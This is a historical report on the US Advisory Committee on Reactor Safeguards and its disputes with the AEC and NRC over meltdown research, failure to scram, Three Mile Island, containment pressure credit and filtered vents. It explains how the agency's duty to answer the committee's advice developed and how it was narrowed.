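Walker's account, which draws on AEC and committee records, confirms that the committee drafted a stronger letter and held it back when the Commission offered a task force. It is fair to call this an exchange, although Seaborg asked for a delay and the committee had its own reasons to agree. The official indexes of letters are less useful here because they are incomplete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS 1966 Letter Reports* lists no separate letter on core meltdown between August and December, but its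 *ACRS 1965 Letter Reports* also omits the pressure-vessel letter, which the committee certainly sent, from the entries for 24 November.

Seaborg instead received the committee's *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), dated 12 October. In the first of its thirteen numbered items, the committee called for vigorous research on how large masses of molten fuel interact with water and steam, and asked industry to develop designs that could deal with a broken pipe followed by a failure of emergency cooling. The AEC therefore got a version of the advice in writing, but without the two-year target or the statement that reactors closer to cities should have greater protection. The licensing board had ordered the Indian Point 2 permit nine days before the report.

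The publication duty did not prevent this arrangement. In a letter about the new law on public access to government records, *PL-89-487, Amending Section 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1966), the committee told Seaborg that it held all its discussions "in private or executive session". Outsiders could read the reports on the two plants, including their conditions on emergency cooling, but could not learn that members had wanted a stronger general warning to accompany them. In 1956 the AEC had concealed the committee's formal advice, but in 1966 the committee itself agreed not to issue the warning.

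### The Ergen task force

The AEC set up the task force in October 1966 under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a former member of the committee. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutes that the AEC funded. The AEC asked them to consider whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown, how molten fuel would behave, and whether new designs could cope with it. It wanted an answer in about two months.

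The work took a year. In December 1966 Ergen warned the committee that the task force's report might be "too optimistic", given the group's membership. He and a minority of his colleagues thought that many of the draft conclusions about emergency cooling rested on judgment rather than solid fact. They considered writing a dissent, but dropped the idea when the others agreed to revisions. The AEC then also asked for changes, and at its staff's urging the task force put more emphasis on careful reactor design and the low probability of severe accidents.

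Even so, the report the AEC published in October 1967 was the first official public acknowledgement that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach containment. If emergency cooling failed after the largest pipe broke, the task force thought molten fuel would probably penetrate the containment within a few hours to a few days. It also concluded that existing cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent this. It recommended more research on emergency cooling and stricter standards for pipes, pumps and valves, but only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a meltdown.

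The AEC published the report as quietly as it could. The staff had drafted several press releases, including a lengthy summary of the findings, and the Commission chose the least informative one. It also withdrew the report's number in an AEC series, which made copies harder to obtain. A filing note attached to the NRC's copy of the Advisory Committee's pressure-vessel letter lists the report as a 226-page document "on file in Public Document Room".

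The staff thought the task force was too optimistic about the evidence for emergency cooling, because existing tests did not adequately cover the conditions of a real accident. In April 1967 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1967) had already told the AEC's director of reactor development that studies of emergency cooling paid too little attention to fuel that had bent or broken out of shape. Water might not reach every part of a distorted core. The metal cladding around the fuel could also react with steam well below its melting point, which would produce more heat and hydrogen and could make the cladding brittle enough to shatter. The task force gave this problem little attention.

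The committee sent Seaborg its comments in a formal letter on 26 February 1968. It praised the task force for "a valuable service" but regretted that the report had so little on new designs. According to Nuclear News, the committee recommended a "positive approach" to studying whether protective measures against a meltdown could work, along with vigorous research on how a large meltdown would develop. In the letter, the committee made much of the case it had withheld in 1966. The licensing board had ordered the permit for Indian Point 2 about 16 months earlier.

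### How much credit the committee deserves

People connected with the committee wrote much of this history. Okrent helped to draft the withheld letter, and the NRC's catalogue lists the committee as his affiliation for *On History of Evolution of LWR Safety in US*, a manuscript of about 950 pages. Okrent's unpublished manuscript grew into a book. Jordan found the book factual because it relied on official minutes, but would have liked more about the arguments at the meetings. Okrent had deliberately limited how much he interpreted the committee's past actions. Hossein Nourbakhsh, who wrote the *Nuclear News* article, had earlier analysed the EDO's replies for the committee. Walker worked for the regulator and had full access to its records, so his account is a useful check on Okrent's and Nourbakhsh's.

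The committee has a strong claim to credit for the 1966 cooling changes. The staff had approved both Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2 with few reservations, so the AEC would probably have licensed them with weaker systems if the committee had not objected. Evidence from industry also supports the claim. In November 1966 Robert Richards of General Electric, who had no reason to flatter the committee, complained to the staff about the "recent escalation of safeguard requirements" that had followed from Dresden 3.

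It is harder to say whether General Electric made these changes willingly. Lochbaum (2014), in *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference*, recalls that when he taught reactor technology at the NRC, students asked whether the company had volunteered its new safety features or the AEC had compelled them. He found the answer only in Okrent's manuscript, after checking several other documents. The flooding system at Dresden 3 was not quite voluntary or compelled. No rule required it, but the company's customer needed a favourable report, and the committee was delaying it. The changes then spread beyond the two applications. At Okrent's suggestion, the staff advised owners of older plants, some of which had virtually no emergency cooling, to give "top priority" to checking whether their systems were adequate. Owners of plants under construction agreed to improve theirs.

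This route worked because the AEC did not have to accept any advice. The committee's power came from the delay, which a company could end by changing its design. But members could press only for equipment that a manufacturer could offer, and neither manufacturer had a proven way to contain a melted core.

The published letter of 1965 deserves some of the credit for better pressure vessels. C. Rogers McCullough, the committee's former chairman, had publicly raised the same problem that April, and researchers in the United States and Britain were already testing how radiation affected steel. But the staff took the unusual step of writing their own criteria because they thought the committee had found a vital problem. They worked out the details with the committee, Oak Ridge and the AEC's reactor development division.

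Publication also let people outside the AEC read the committee's opinions. Daniel Ford asked the Union of Concerned Scientists for help in opposing the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), he pointed out that the committee itself had considered the plant's expected radioactive releases excessive.

The private bargaining of 1966 is the hardest to assess. *Nuclear News* correctly credits the task force to "prodding by the ACRS" but omits the letter that the committee withheld. The task force produced an important public admission, and the AEC might not have set it up without the threat of that letter. In return, the AEC got another year of licensing large reactors without a public warning from its own advisers. If the committee had sent the letter, the AEC might still have created a task force, much as it had referred the pressure-vessel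 letter to an existing research committee in 1965.

Nourbakhsh also traces later research, including the *Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC's estimate of the probability of severe accidents, to the task force's report and the committee's recommendations. The report and recommendations may have contributed, but other pressures came in between. Finlayson's *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness* describes contested AEC hearings on emergency cooling from 1971 to 1973, involving utilities, manufacturers and outside opponents.

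The committee had little success, by any route, in promoting designs that could survive a meltdown. The staff eventually supported a study of such designs, but the reactor development division ignored the request. In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of its main accident experiment, a test reactor in Idaho, from observing an unchecked loss-of-coolant accident to testing emergency cooling. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the final tests to begin until late 1974. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, Okrent was still arguing that reactors would probably need new features to limit the consequences of a melted core.

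## Failure to shut down, Three Mile Island and the duty to answer

In early 1969, about a year after the committee commented on the meltdown task force, one of its consultants warned that a reactor might fail to shut down when it needed to. The AEC took the warning seriously and began studying the problem that year. More than eleven years later, its successor was still hearing arguments about what to require.

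### An ordinary disturbance without a shutdown

Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core stops the chain reaction. Engineers call a rapid emergency shutdown of this kind a scram. Plants sometimes need one, for example when a pump fails or a turbine stops suddenly. Designers expect such disturbances during a plant's life and call them "anticipated transients". If the rods fail to go in when one occurs, the result is an anticipated transient without scram.

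When the pumps that supply water to a plant's steam generators stop, the control rods normally go into the core, its heat output drops to a small fraction of full power, and backup pumps can remove the remaining heat. If the rods stay out, the core keeps producing far more heat than the plant can remove. The cooling water heats up and expands, and the pressure may exceed what the pipes and vessel can withstand.

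In a boiling-water reactor the danger can build faster. If the valves on the steam lines close, pressure rises and collapses steam bubbles in the core. The denser water sustains the chain reaction better, so power rises and pushes the pressure higher.

Designers guard against failure by duplicating equipment. If two independent channels can each trigger a scram, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts, they should fail together about once in a million. But this calculation holds only if the failures are unrelated. If the same manufacturing defect or maintenance error disables both channels once in 10,000 attempts, the system will fail about a hundred times as often as the designers calculated, and a third identical channel would hardly help. Engineers call such shared failures common-mode or common-cause failures.

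### From a warning to a decade of studies

Nuclear News dates the consultant's warning to January 1969. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* identifies him as E. P. Epler and dates the warning to February, when the committee's discussions began.

The committee soon raised the problem in its reports on two plants, Hatch 1 in Georgia and Brunswick in North Carolina. It recommended that the applicants study ways to prevent common failures from blocking a scram, as well as design features that would "make tolerable the consequences of failure to scram during anticipated transients". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* traces this wording to a committee meeting in May 1969. The AEC had to make these reports public because they were about applications, unlike the general letter on pressure vessels.

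The AEC considered the advice. In April 1972 its director of regulation, Manning Muntzing, sent the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards the staff's proposed requirements. The committee replied twelve days later, drawing on several full meetings, twelve subcommittee meetings and discussions with manufacturers. In September 1973 the staff published a technical report, WASH-1270. A citizens' group, OCRE, later told a licensing board that the staff had concluded by then that boiling-water reactors needed prompt action.

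The manufacturers also replied. In slides for the NRC staff, GE (1978) set out the regulator's requests beside its own responses:

| Regulator's step | General Electric's response |
|---|---|
| 1969: request for a study | March 1971: report on common-mode failure in electrical systems |
| 1973: WASH-1270, which called for measures to limit the consequences | June 1975: second report |
| 1975: status report, with a numerical safety goal | June and September 1976: reports on consequences and reliability |
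| 1978: new staff study, NUREG-0460 | August 1978: presentation to a committee subcommittee |

Each response gave the staff more to analyse. The study that began the last round, NUREG-0460, itself grew to four volumes by March 1980.

### How rare was rare enough?

Companies argued that a failure to scram during a disturbance was too unlikely to justify expensive changes to plants. General Electric's presentation covered the reliability of the scram system, a "realistic" comparison of the value and impact of new requirements, and the risk to the public. This reasoning is sound within limits. The risk depends on the frequency of disturbances multiplied by how often the rods then fail, and if that product is tiny, the money may save more lives elsewhere.

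Many nuclear experts shared this confidence about serious accidents in general. The Union of Concerned Scientists recalled that Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Chauncey Starr of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the odds of such an accident to those of an airliner crashing into Yankee Stadium during a World Series game.

The committee had answered the argument in September 1970. It concluded that, even with scram systems as reliable as existing ones had proved to be, serious events would occur "at an unacceptably high rate" once many reactors were running, because a risk that looks negligible at one plant can add up across an industry.

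The staff later put the chance of a scram failure at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 attempts. They expected events that could have serious consequences about twice every 10,000 reactor-years, or once every 50 years across 100 reactors. They wanted no more than one unacceptable event per million reactor-years, or one every 10,000 years across the same 100 reactors.

Operating experience could not prove that plants met this target. If a system works in every one of *n* independent trials, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Suppose each reactor needs five scrams a year and every failure is serious. The target would then allow one failure in five million scrams, and demonstrating that rate would take about 15 million scrams without a failure, or 30,000 years of operation for a hundred reactors. Analysts could only calculate such low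 rates, and the usual calculation assumed the independence that Epler had questioned.

The industry still had reasonable complaints. The staff's estimate rested on very few events, including only one potential scram failure at an American commercial reactor. General Electric's slides also objected that the staff gave "no credit for scram system improvements", so a company could not meet the requirement by making the rods more reliable. The staff's position is defensible if nobody can predict which common fault will defeat the improved system, but it ruled out the most obvious remedy. The staff did relax its numerical target. General Electric listed the 1975 goal as one in ten million, and the later target was ten times less demanding.

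By April 1980 the dispute overlapped with the response to Three Mile Island, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested coordinating the installation of equipment for the two programmes and making their requirements compatible. That October, General Electric, an industry association and Gerald Lellouche of the Electric Power Research Institute put their case to the commissioners in a meeting recorded in NRC's *Presentation by GE, AIF, and G. Lellouche (EPRI) on Anticipated Transients* (1980). A group of utilities then petitioned for a rule of its own and submitted a supporting technical report on 31 December 1981.

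On the usual account, the dispute ended only after automatic shutdowns failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983. The NRC adopted a rule the next year, fifteen years after Epler's warning.

### Small leaks before Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 also began with an ordinary disturbance, the loss of water to the steam generators. The control rods went in as intended. But a relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure failed to close, so cooling water continued to escape.

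The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held. But when the tank leaks at the top, steam can form elsewhere in the system and push water up into it, so the gauge can show plenty of water while the core is running short. The operators at Three Mile Island thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling.

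Something similar had already happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio on 24 September 1977. Derivan, the plant's shift supervisor that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The event also began with a loss of water to the steam generators and a relief valve that stayed open. Babcock and Wilcox had designed both reactors.

Within weeks of that event, the NRC also had a relevant analysis of small breaks in Babcock and Wilcox reactors. Its author was Carlyle Michelson, a nuclear engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal utility. NRC (2024) lists documents on when the agency received his work and gives the date as October 1977, about 17 months before the accident. Michelson later directed an NRC office that analysed operating experience, and then joined the committee. Jesse Ebersole, another engineer from the same utility, was a member by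 early 1980.

The analysis was Michelson's own work, not a letter report from the full committee, so the NRC did not have to treat it as the committee's advice. Even a letter report would have reached control rooms only after the NRC staff recognized its importance and alerted plant owners, and the owners changed their procedures and training.

Ten days after the accident, the ACRS told the NRC's chairman in its *Interim Report on Recent Accident at the Three Mile Island Nuclear Station* (1979) that operators would find a small break combined with other abnormal conditions very hard to understand and control. It asked for more analysis as soon as possible.

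In October 1979 Commissioner John Ahearne asked whether the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had adequate procedures for passing on recommendations and questions, including those from individual members. By the time the committee replied in December, Ahearne was chairman of the Commission. The committee admitted that its procedures had been "deficient in some respects" and that it needed to explain its concerns more clearly and say which were most important. But it complained that the staff's replies were sometimes late or inadequate. When the committee wrote to the Commission, the Commission often forwarded the letter to the staff, and the committee could not always tell whether the commissioners had paid attention to it.

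An exchange that autumn shows how loose the system was. The committee had sent twelve recommendations for safety studies on 14 August, and by 6 September Ahearne was asking what the staff had done about them. Denton, the head of the NRC's reactor office, replied in a memo, *ACRS Letter*, that a task force on the accident had directly addressed five of them.

Relations were slow to improve. In February 1980 the staff told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that a large set of requirements for new operating licences had been approved earlier that day. The committee protested that its advice had been "largely ignored by the Commission" and warned against a "rush to judgment".

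### What the Kemeny panel recommended

The history *Three Mile Island* calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. This report calls it "the Kemeny panel" to avoid confusion with the NRC's own Commission.

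In its *Commission Recommendations*, the panel proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but wanted to keep and strengthen the ACRS. It valued the committee as an independent technical check, and feared that making its members full-time federal employees might compromise their independence and quality. The panel also wanted to give the committee a larger staff and let it choose which licence applications to review.

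The panel also wanted to give the committee new legal powers. If the committee chose to review an application, it would be able to take part in the licensing hearing as a party, raise any safety issue and "require formal response by the agency to any submission it makes". It would have similar rights in rulemakings, including the power to start one.

The Kemeny panel proposed a duty to answer every submission from the committee. The proposal was about licensing proceedings, and the panel's next recommendation extended similar rights to rulemaking. It is less clear whether the duty would have covered a general letter on research. Even if it did not, it would have covered the committee's reports on individual reactors, which section 2.809 does not cover.

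A second inquiry, which the NRC commissioned from a group led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, was more critical. ACRS (1980) summarised the group's complaints in a letter of 12 March. The group considered the committee the only body capable of informed, independent input into licensing, but thought it had not lived up to its potential. It complained that the committee's letters were cryptic, that the NRC staff sometimes settled safety issues before the committee wrote, and that licensing boards could disregard the committee's recommendations.

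The committee accepted some of this criticism. It called the failure to follow up its recommendations, or to "close the loop", a serious problem. But it opposed the group's proposal to add five full-time members who would also sit on a new safety board, because this would create two classes of member.

One member had already complained that the committee did not check what happened to its advice. In a note on the committee's letterhead dated 4 February 1980, the member wrote that the NRC staff had to turn "generally broad and somewhat vague" advice into specific actions, and asked why the committee did not review the result. The writer was probably Ebersole, since minutes from two days later list his comments on the same subject. The procedures subcommittee agreed that the relevant subcommittee's chairman, helped by an engineer on the committee's own staff, should examine the results and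 tell the committee where the NRC staff had not adequately carried out its recommendations.

### How the duty became narrower

The committee turned down much of what the Kemeny panel had proposed for it. In its reply of 15 January 1980, ACRS (1980) agreed that it should not have to review every application, but declined to become a party in licensing hearings because it feared this would damage its advisory role and its practice of reaching conclusions together. It also opposed letting members testify individually, except as private citizens.

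The committee told Ahearne that it would prefer to see the statute changed to require that its recommendations on a licence be "treated as substantive issues during the hearing". It separately asked the Commission and staff for a specific procedure for handling its recommendations and giving reasons for the action taken. It did not take up the panel's proposal for a legal right to a reply.

The committee had good reasons to avoid becoming a party. Its part-time experts would have had to argue against applicants' lawyers, and their advice might have become more guarded. But a duty to reply did not require the committee to be a party. The panel had recommended party status and a duty to reply in the same paragraph, and the committee answered both together with a proposal that needed an Act of Congress.

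Rulemaking was easier because the NRC could change its own regulations. In February the committee's procedures subcommittee considered a draft paper, attached to the minutes (ACRS, 1980), proposing that the Commission publicly answer rulemaking recommendations within a reasonable time, such as 30 days. The panel had called for a formal response to any submission. The paper cited that call but applied it only to rulemaking, and concluded that the proposed reply would satisfy it.

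The paper also compared four points at which the committee might comment on a draft rule. Before publication, the staff would be most open to suggestions, but the committee would not have seen public comments. After the hearings, the committee would have more information, but the staff might be less willing to change its position, and changes could cause long delays. The subcommittee preferred to choose the timing case by case and avoid waiting until the end.

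The NRC's general counsel, Leonard Bickwit, put the proposal to the Commission on 31 March. His version kept the 30-day deadline and required the Commission to give reasons if it declined or deferred a recommendation. Both documents would go into the public document room. According to *SECY-80-169* (Chilk, 1980), four commissioners approved the general approach and Victor Gilinsky did not take part. Ahearne thought the procedures needed more development.

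The commissioners approved the rule by three votes to one in the final vote on 9 April 1981, during a two-minute meeting (NRC, *Affirmation Session 81-15*, 1981). Gilinsky supported giving the committee a chance to comment on draft rules but opposed the duty to reply. The transcript records no reasons for any of the votes. NRC's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1981), published on 17 April, became section 2.809, whose deadline is now 90 days.

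At the same meeting, the commissioners unanimously approved a memorandum of understanding between the EDO and the committee. The memorandum was probably the forerunner of the agreement that later governed replies to most of the committee's letters.

| Kemeny panel's proposal | Committee's position in 1980 | Present law |
|---|---|---|
| Let the committee choose which applications to review | Agreed, with public notice when it declined | It must still review each application under section 182b |
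| Let it join licensing hearings as a party | Preferred that hearings address its recommendations | Section 182b contains neither provision |
| Require a formal response to any submission | Asked for a procedure that would include reasons | The Commission must answer only recommendations to start a rulemaking |
| Give it power to start a rulemaking | Expected the Commission to act when asked | The Commission may refuse, with reasons |

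The new rule's duty to answer did not cover the committee's advice on research. In May 1981 Senator Alan Simpson asked whether the NRC was giving that advice adequate consideration. Mark (1981) replied in *ACRS Response to Questions in Senator Alan K. Simpson's Letter* that the agency had considered most of the committee's proposals, but had carried out some promptly, some only after repeated requests, and others in a token way or not at all.

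### Would a duty to answer have helped?

A duty to answer would probably have done little to speed the decision on failures to scram. The AEC accepted that the problem deserved attention, and its staff proposed requirements within about three years. The delay came afterwards, as the staff and manufacturers argued over probabilities and costs. Section 2.809 lets the Commission reply that it will study a recommendation, so the AEC could have complied in 1969 and still spent the next decade on studies. The rule also would not have applied to the Hatch and Brunswick reports, in which the committee asked applicants for studies rather than the AEC for a new regulation.

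Requiring the AEC to publish its reasons for each deferral might have helped slightly, because outsiders could have checked whether those reasons changed or were simply repeated. The Kemeny panel separately recommended that the agency set deadlines for resolving safety issues affecting many plants, which was a more direct remedy. A deadline would have required a decision even if the evidence about common failures remained incomplete.

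At Three Mile Island, a broad duty to reply could have made more difference, but only if the committee had first turned Michelson's analysis into formal advice. If it had written to the NRC in October 1977, a 90-day deadline would have expired in January 1978, 14 months before the accident. The staff would have had to state their position on small breaks in writing, and might have connected the analysis with the recent event at Davis-Besse. They could still have sent a reassuring answer and left the operators' instructions unchanged. Section 2.809 itself would have required a reply only if the committee had asked for a new rule, but the operators needed better instructions for reading a gauge.

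## Public disagreement over containment pressure and filtered vents, 2007 to 2013

In February 2007 the committee supported a 5% power increase at Browns Ferry 1, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, but questioned an assumption by the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, that raised pressure in the containment building would keep emergency pumps working during a fire. The committee and the NRC staff argued over such assumptions until 2011, when the Commission decided between them. The Commission had to decide between them again in 2013, after they disagreed about radiation filters.

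### Why the pumps may need extra pressure

When a large pipe breaks in a boiling-water reactor, emergency pumps send water to the core from the suppression pool, a large body of water inside the containment. As the Union of Concerned Scientists (2004) explains, decay heat warms the water, which spills out through the broken pipe and drains back to the pool, making the pool hotter. Pressurised-water reactors eventually do much the same with water that collects on the containment floor.

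Water boils when the pressure on it falls below its vapour pressure, which rises with temperature. In a centrifugal pump the lowest pressure is near the inlet. If hot water boils there, steam takes up space that water should fill, and the pump delivers less. The steam bubbles then collapse deeper in the pump, where the pressure is higher. Engineers call this formation and collapse of bubbles cavitation. According to the NRC's *The Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Reactor Safety Analysis*, a single collapse may produce a pressure of about 10,000 atmospheres. Thousands of collapses can pit the pump's spinning wheel and damage its shaft, seals and bearings.

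To prevent it, there must be enough pressure at the inlet to keep the water liquid. Engineers express the available pressure as the height of a column of water, called the net positive suction head:

*H* = (*P* − *P*ᵥ) / (*ρg*) + *z* − *h*

Here *P* is the pressure in the containment above the water and *P*ᵥ is the water's vapour pressure. Dividing their difference by the water's density *ρ* times gravity *g* converts it to a height. The pool's surface is a height *z* above the pump inlet, and *h* is the head lost to friction in the pipes and strainers. Each pump has a required head, which engineers usually define as the head at which cavitation has cut the pump's output head by 3%.

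Suppose a pump requires 7 metres, the pool's surface is 4 metres above the inlet, and friction takes away 1.5 metres. These figures are invented, but the water properties are real:

| | Pool at 80°C, normal pressure | Pool at 90°C, normal pressure | Pool at 90°C, accident pressure counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment pressure | 101.3 kPa | 101.3 kPa | 122.0 kPa |
| Vapour pressure | 47.4 kPa | 70.2 kPa | 70.2 kPa |
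| Head from the pressure difference | 5.7 m | 3.3 m | 5.5 m |
| Elevation minus friction | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Available head | 8.2 m | 5.8 m | 8.0 m |
| Compared with the required 7 m | Adequate | 1.2 m short | Adequate |

Raising a reactor's power increases its decay heat, which makes the pool hotter in an accident, so a pump that was adequate at the old power may not be adequate at the new one. But steam and hot gas from the accident also raise the pressure in the containment, and an owner can ask the NRC for permission to include that pressure when calculating whether the pump is adequate. The NRC calls this "credit" for containment accident pressure.

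The extra pressure in the last column is 3 pounds per square inch (psi). Tennessee Valley Authority's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Extended Power Uprate Credit for Containment Overpressure* (2007) lists the same amount for a pipe break, to support a larger power increase. The company wanted 10 psi for a fire, 7 for a failure to scram and 2 for a complete loss of alternating-current power.

### The committee's objection

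If the pumps need the containment's pressure, a serious leak could stop the emergency cooling, damage the core and let radioactive material out. In the example above, the pump would be 1.2 metres short as soon as the extra pressure escaped. The committee wanted to keep cooling and containment independent, as part of "defence in depth", the practice of using several layers of protection in case one fails.

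The Committee had first raised the problem in the late 1960s. In response, the AEC issued nonbinding guidance in November 1970 that designers should assume no increase in containment pressure. The AEC did not apply this guidance to plants it had already licensed on the assumption that pressure would increase.

More exceptions followed. In 1992 loose insulation blocked pump strainers at the Barsebäck reactor in Sweden, and American reactor owners had to plan for much more debris. This raised the friction term in their calculations, and some asked for credit for containment pressure to make up the difference. Owners who wanted to run their reactors at higher power also asked for this credit.

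The committee's own advice shifted over this period. In June 1997 it said that allowing some credit was not acceptable. That December, after further meetings with the staff, it accepted the practice in *Credit for Containment Overpressure* (1997) but wanted the staff to consider accidents other than pipe breaks. In September 2005 it advised that credit should "only be selectively granted". Four months later it supported a power increase at Vermont Yankee that relied on credit, while noting that it had historically opposed general approval. The staff could fairly point out that the committee kept accepting credit at particular plants despite its objections in principle.

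By June 2010 the committee's position was more definite. Borchardt (2011) summarised it for the commissioners in a staff paper, *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System* (SECY-11-0014). The committee wanted an owner to show first that it could not practically remove the need for credit by changing or retesting equipment. The owner should then assess the added risk at its own plant, including the risk from fires, earthquakes and operators' mistakes. The NRC should allow credit only if the added risk was small.

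### The staff's answer

Borchardt, who headed the NRC staff, conceded that pressure credit could make cooling depend on containment and so weaken defence in depth, but he argued that no regulation required cooling and containment to be independent. The NRC's standard accident analyses already assumed an intact containment, and owners had to test it for leaks. Emergency pumps could also tolerate some cavitation.

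The staff had estimated the added risk for one older type of boiling-water reactor and found it very small. The committee called the work helpful but noted that it omitted earthquakes, fires and operators' actions that could affect the pressure. The staff replied that they could not demand a fuller study from each owner. Under Commission policy, they needed special circumstances to require a risk analysis from an applicant that had not based its case on risk.

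They also refused to judge whether new equipment was practical, because their job was to decide whether an owner's proposal was safe, not whether the owner had alternatives. Under this position applicants know what they must prove, but an owner can give up a margin of safety even where keeping it would be cheap.

The industry argued in part that the calculations exaggerated the problem, because analysts normally chose pessimistic values for several inputs at once. In February 2008 Richard Lobel of the NRC staff told ACRS that some plants appeared to need credit for containment pressure because of this caution rather than their physical design. Owners of boiling-water reactors proposed a statistical method to measure and reduce the caution. Tennessee Valley Authority's *Browns Ferry*, a document for the utility's power application, compared its approach with the guidance in the committee's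 March 2009 letter, which had asked for credit to be limited in amount and duration.

The committee and the staff disagreed largely about who had to prove what. The committee wanted owners to prove that they needed the credit and that it added little risk. The staff started from the NRC's rule on "backfits", under which the agency must usually show that a new requirement for existing plants would bring a substantial gain in safety at a justified cost. The staff's argument is strong for plants already using the credit, and Borchardt counted 79 reactors, out of 104 operating, that did not meet the 1970 guidance. It is weaker when an owner asks to raise a reactor's power, because the owner is seeking the change.

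Borchardt gave the commissioners two options:

- **Option 1:** resume the delayed reviews under new guidance on uncertainty and margins, and delete the older guidance against pressure credit.
- **Option 2:** resume the reviews but also study whether eliminating some or all of the credit would be worth the cost. He estimated that this would take an extra 2.2 staff-years in fiscal 2012.

He recommended Option 1, under which the staff would stop considering the committee's remaining objections in their reviews.

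### The Commission's vote

The commissioners had been slow to decide. Twice in 2008 they told the staff to keep working on the staff's differences with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In June 2009 William Shack explained the committee's position to them in person, and a year later its chairman, Said Abdel-Khalik, reported on the new draft guidance. The Commission asked for a paper setting out where the two sides agreed and disagreed only after that report. Two applications for licence changes were on hold by the time the paper arrived. The committee's disagreement had caused delay, as in 1966, but this time the commissioners could end it by voting.

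The committee sent its comments on the paper to the Commission on 17 February 2011. It called pressure credit "a serious compromise of the independence of the prevention and mitigation functions". The next day the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against the staff and quoted those words. The other four commissioners had all voted for Option 1 by 4 March, a week before the Fukushima accident began. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011), dated 15 March, includes each commissioner's reasons.

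Commissioner Apostolakis wrote the most detailed reply to the committee. He relied on a 1999 definition of defence in depth as "successive compensatory measures", which did not require the measures to be independent. He thought the essential point was a reasonable balance between preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and limiting the consequences. He acknowledged in a footnote that "reasonable people may disagree" about whether pressure credit upset that balance. The other three members of the majority adopted his analysis.

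The NRC's own texts also supported the committee's reading. The agency's online glossary defined defence in depth as "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", and the staff quoted that definition in the background paper they gave the commissioners. A regulatory guide on changes to plants included the test "Independence of barriers is not degraded". Apostolakis discussed this guide and asked the staff to rewrite it in more precise language. His request was sensible, but it also suggests that the majority was choosing between two plausible readings.

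The majority saw some merit in the committee's criticism. Commissioner Magwood was frustrated by the delay, but agreed that the agency had never fully assessed the risk of leaks from older containments in earthquakes and fires. He wanted the staff to assess it and to consult the committee on the scope of the work. Commissioner Ostendorff credited the committee's criticism with improving the NRC's knowledge of how the pumps would perform.

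| Issue | Committee | Staff | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the owner show that new equipment is impractical? | Yes | No | No |
| Must it assess the risk at its own plant? | Yes | Only in special circumstances | Followed the staff |
| Must reviews take account of uncertainty and margin? | Yes | Yes, after the committee recommended it | Yes |

The committee therefore lost the argument about independence but changed how the NRC reviewed the calculations. The reactor manufacturer GE Hitachi later revised its statistical method to address the new guidance. The effect on existing plants was limited. Slides about a meeting between the NRC staff and owners of pressurised-water reactors treat the guidance as applying when an owner changes its pump calculations. They also describe the Commission's choice as an answer to a long-standing question from the committee.

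According to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) 2011 Letter Reports*, the EDO replied to the committee's February letter on 27 March, 12 days after the Commission announced its decision. The reply came well within the 90 days that section 2.809 allows for rulemaking recommendations, but too late to influence the vote. A reply deadline is little help if the decision can come first, though in this case the commissioners already had the staff's arguments from the January paper.

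The decision also limited what the committee could achieve later. In a 2014 letter, ACRS recorded that the staff had rejected its advice to account explicitly for uncertainty when analysing the suction head for another design. The staff cited the Commission's approval of Option 1, although the majority in that vote had welcomed the committee's earlier work on uncertainty.

If the advice and votes had stayed private, outsiders would have seen the NRC approve power increases without knowing that its chairman had objected. They could not have known that the staff's risk estimate left out fires and earthquakes, or checked the majority's definition against the glossary. Outsiders could read the committee's February letter because of the NRC's usual practice rather than the statutory duty, since the letter was about a staff policy paper.

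### Filtered vents after Fukushima

At Fukushima, hydrogen explosions damaged reactor buildings while operators struggled to cool the cores and relieve pressure. The plant had boiling-water reactors with Mark I containments, a relatively small design also common in the United States. Too much pressure can break such a containment, so operators may need to release some gas through a vent first.

After core damage the gas may be highly radioactive. An ordinary vent only relieves the pressure, while a filtered vent also passes the gas through a device outside the containment, often a tank of water, that traps much of the radioactive material before the gas reaches the air. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* explains that American plants had filters built for normal operation and less severe accidents, but not for serious ones. When owners installed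 stronger "hardened" vents, they routed the pipes around the filters and straight to the atmosphere.

On 12 March 2012 the NRC ordered reliable hardened vents at 31 reactors with Mark I or the similar Mark II containments. The order did not require the vents to work after the core had melted. The staff then considered whether to go further. In slides for a Commission meeting on 6 December, NRC (2012) listed the choices in the staff's paper, SECY-12-0157:

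| Option | What it involved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the March 2012 order |
| 2 | Require vents that could work in a severe accident |
| 3 | Require filtered vents |
| 4 | Set performance goals and let owners propose ways to meet them |

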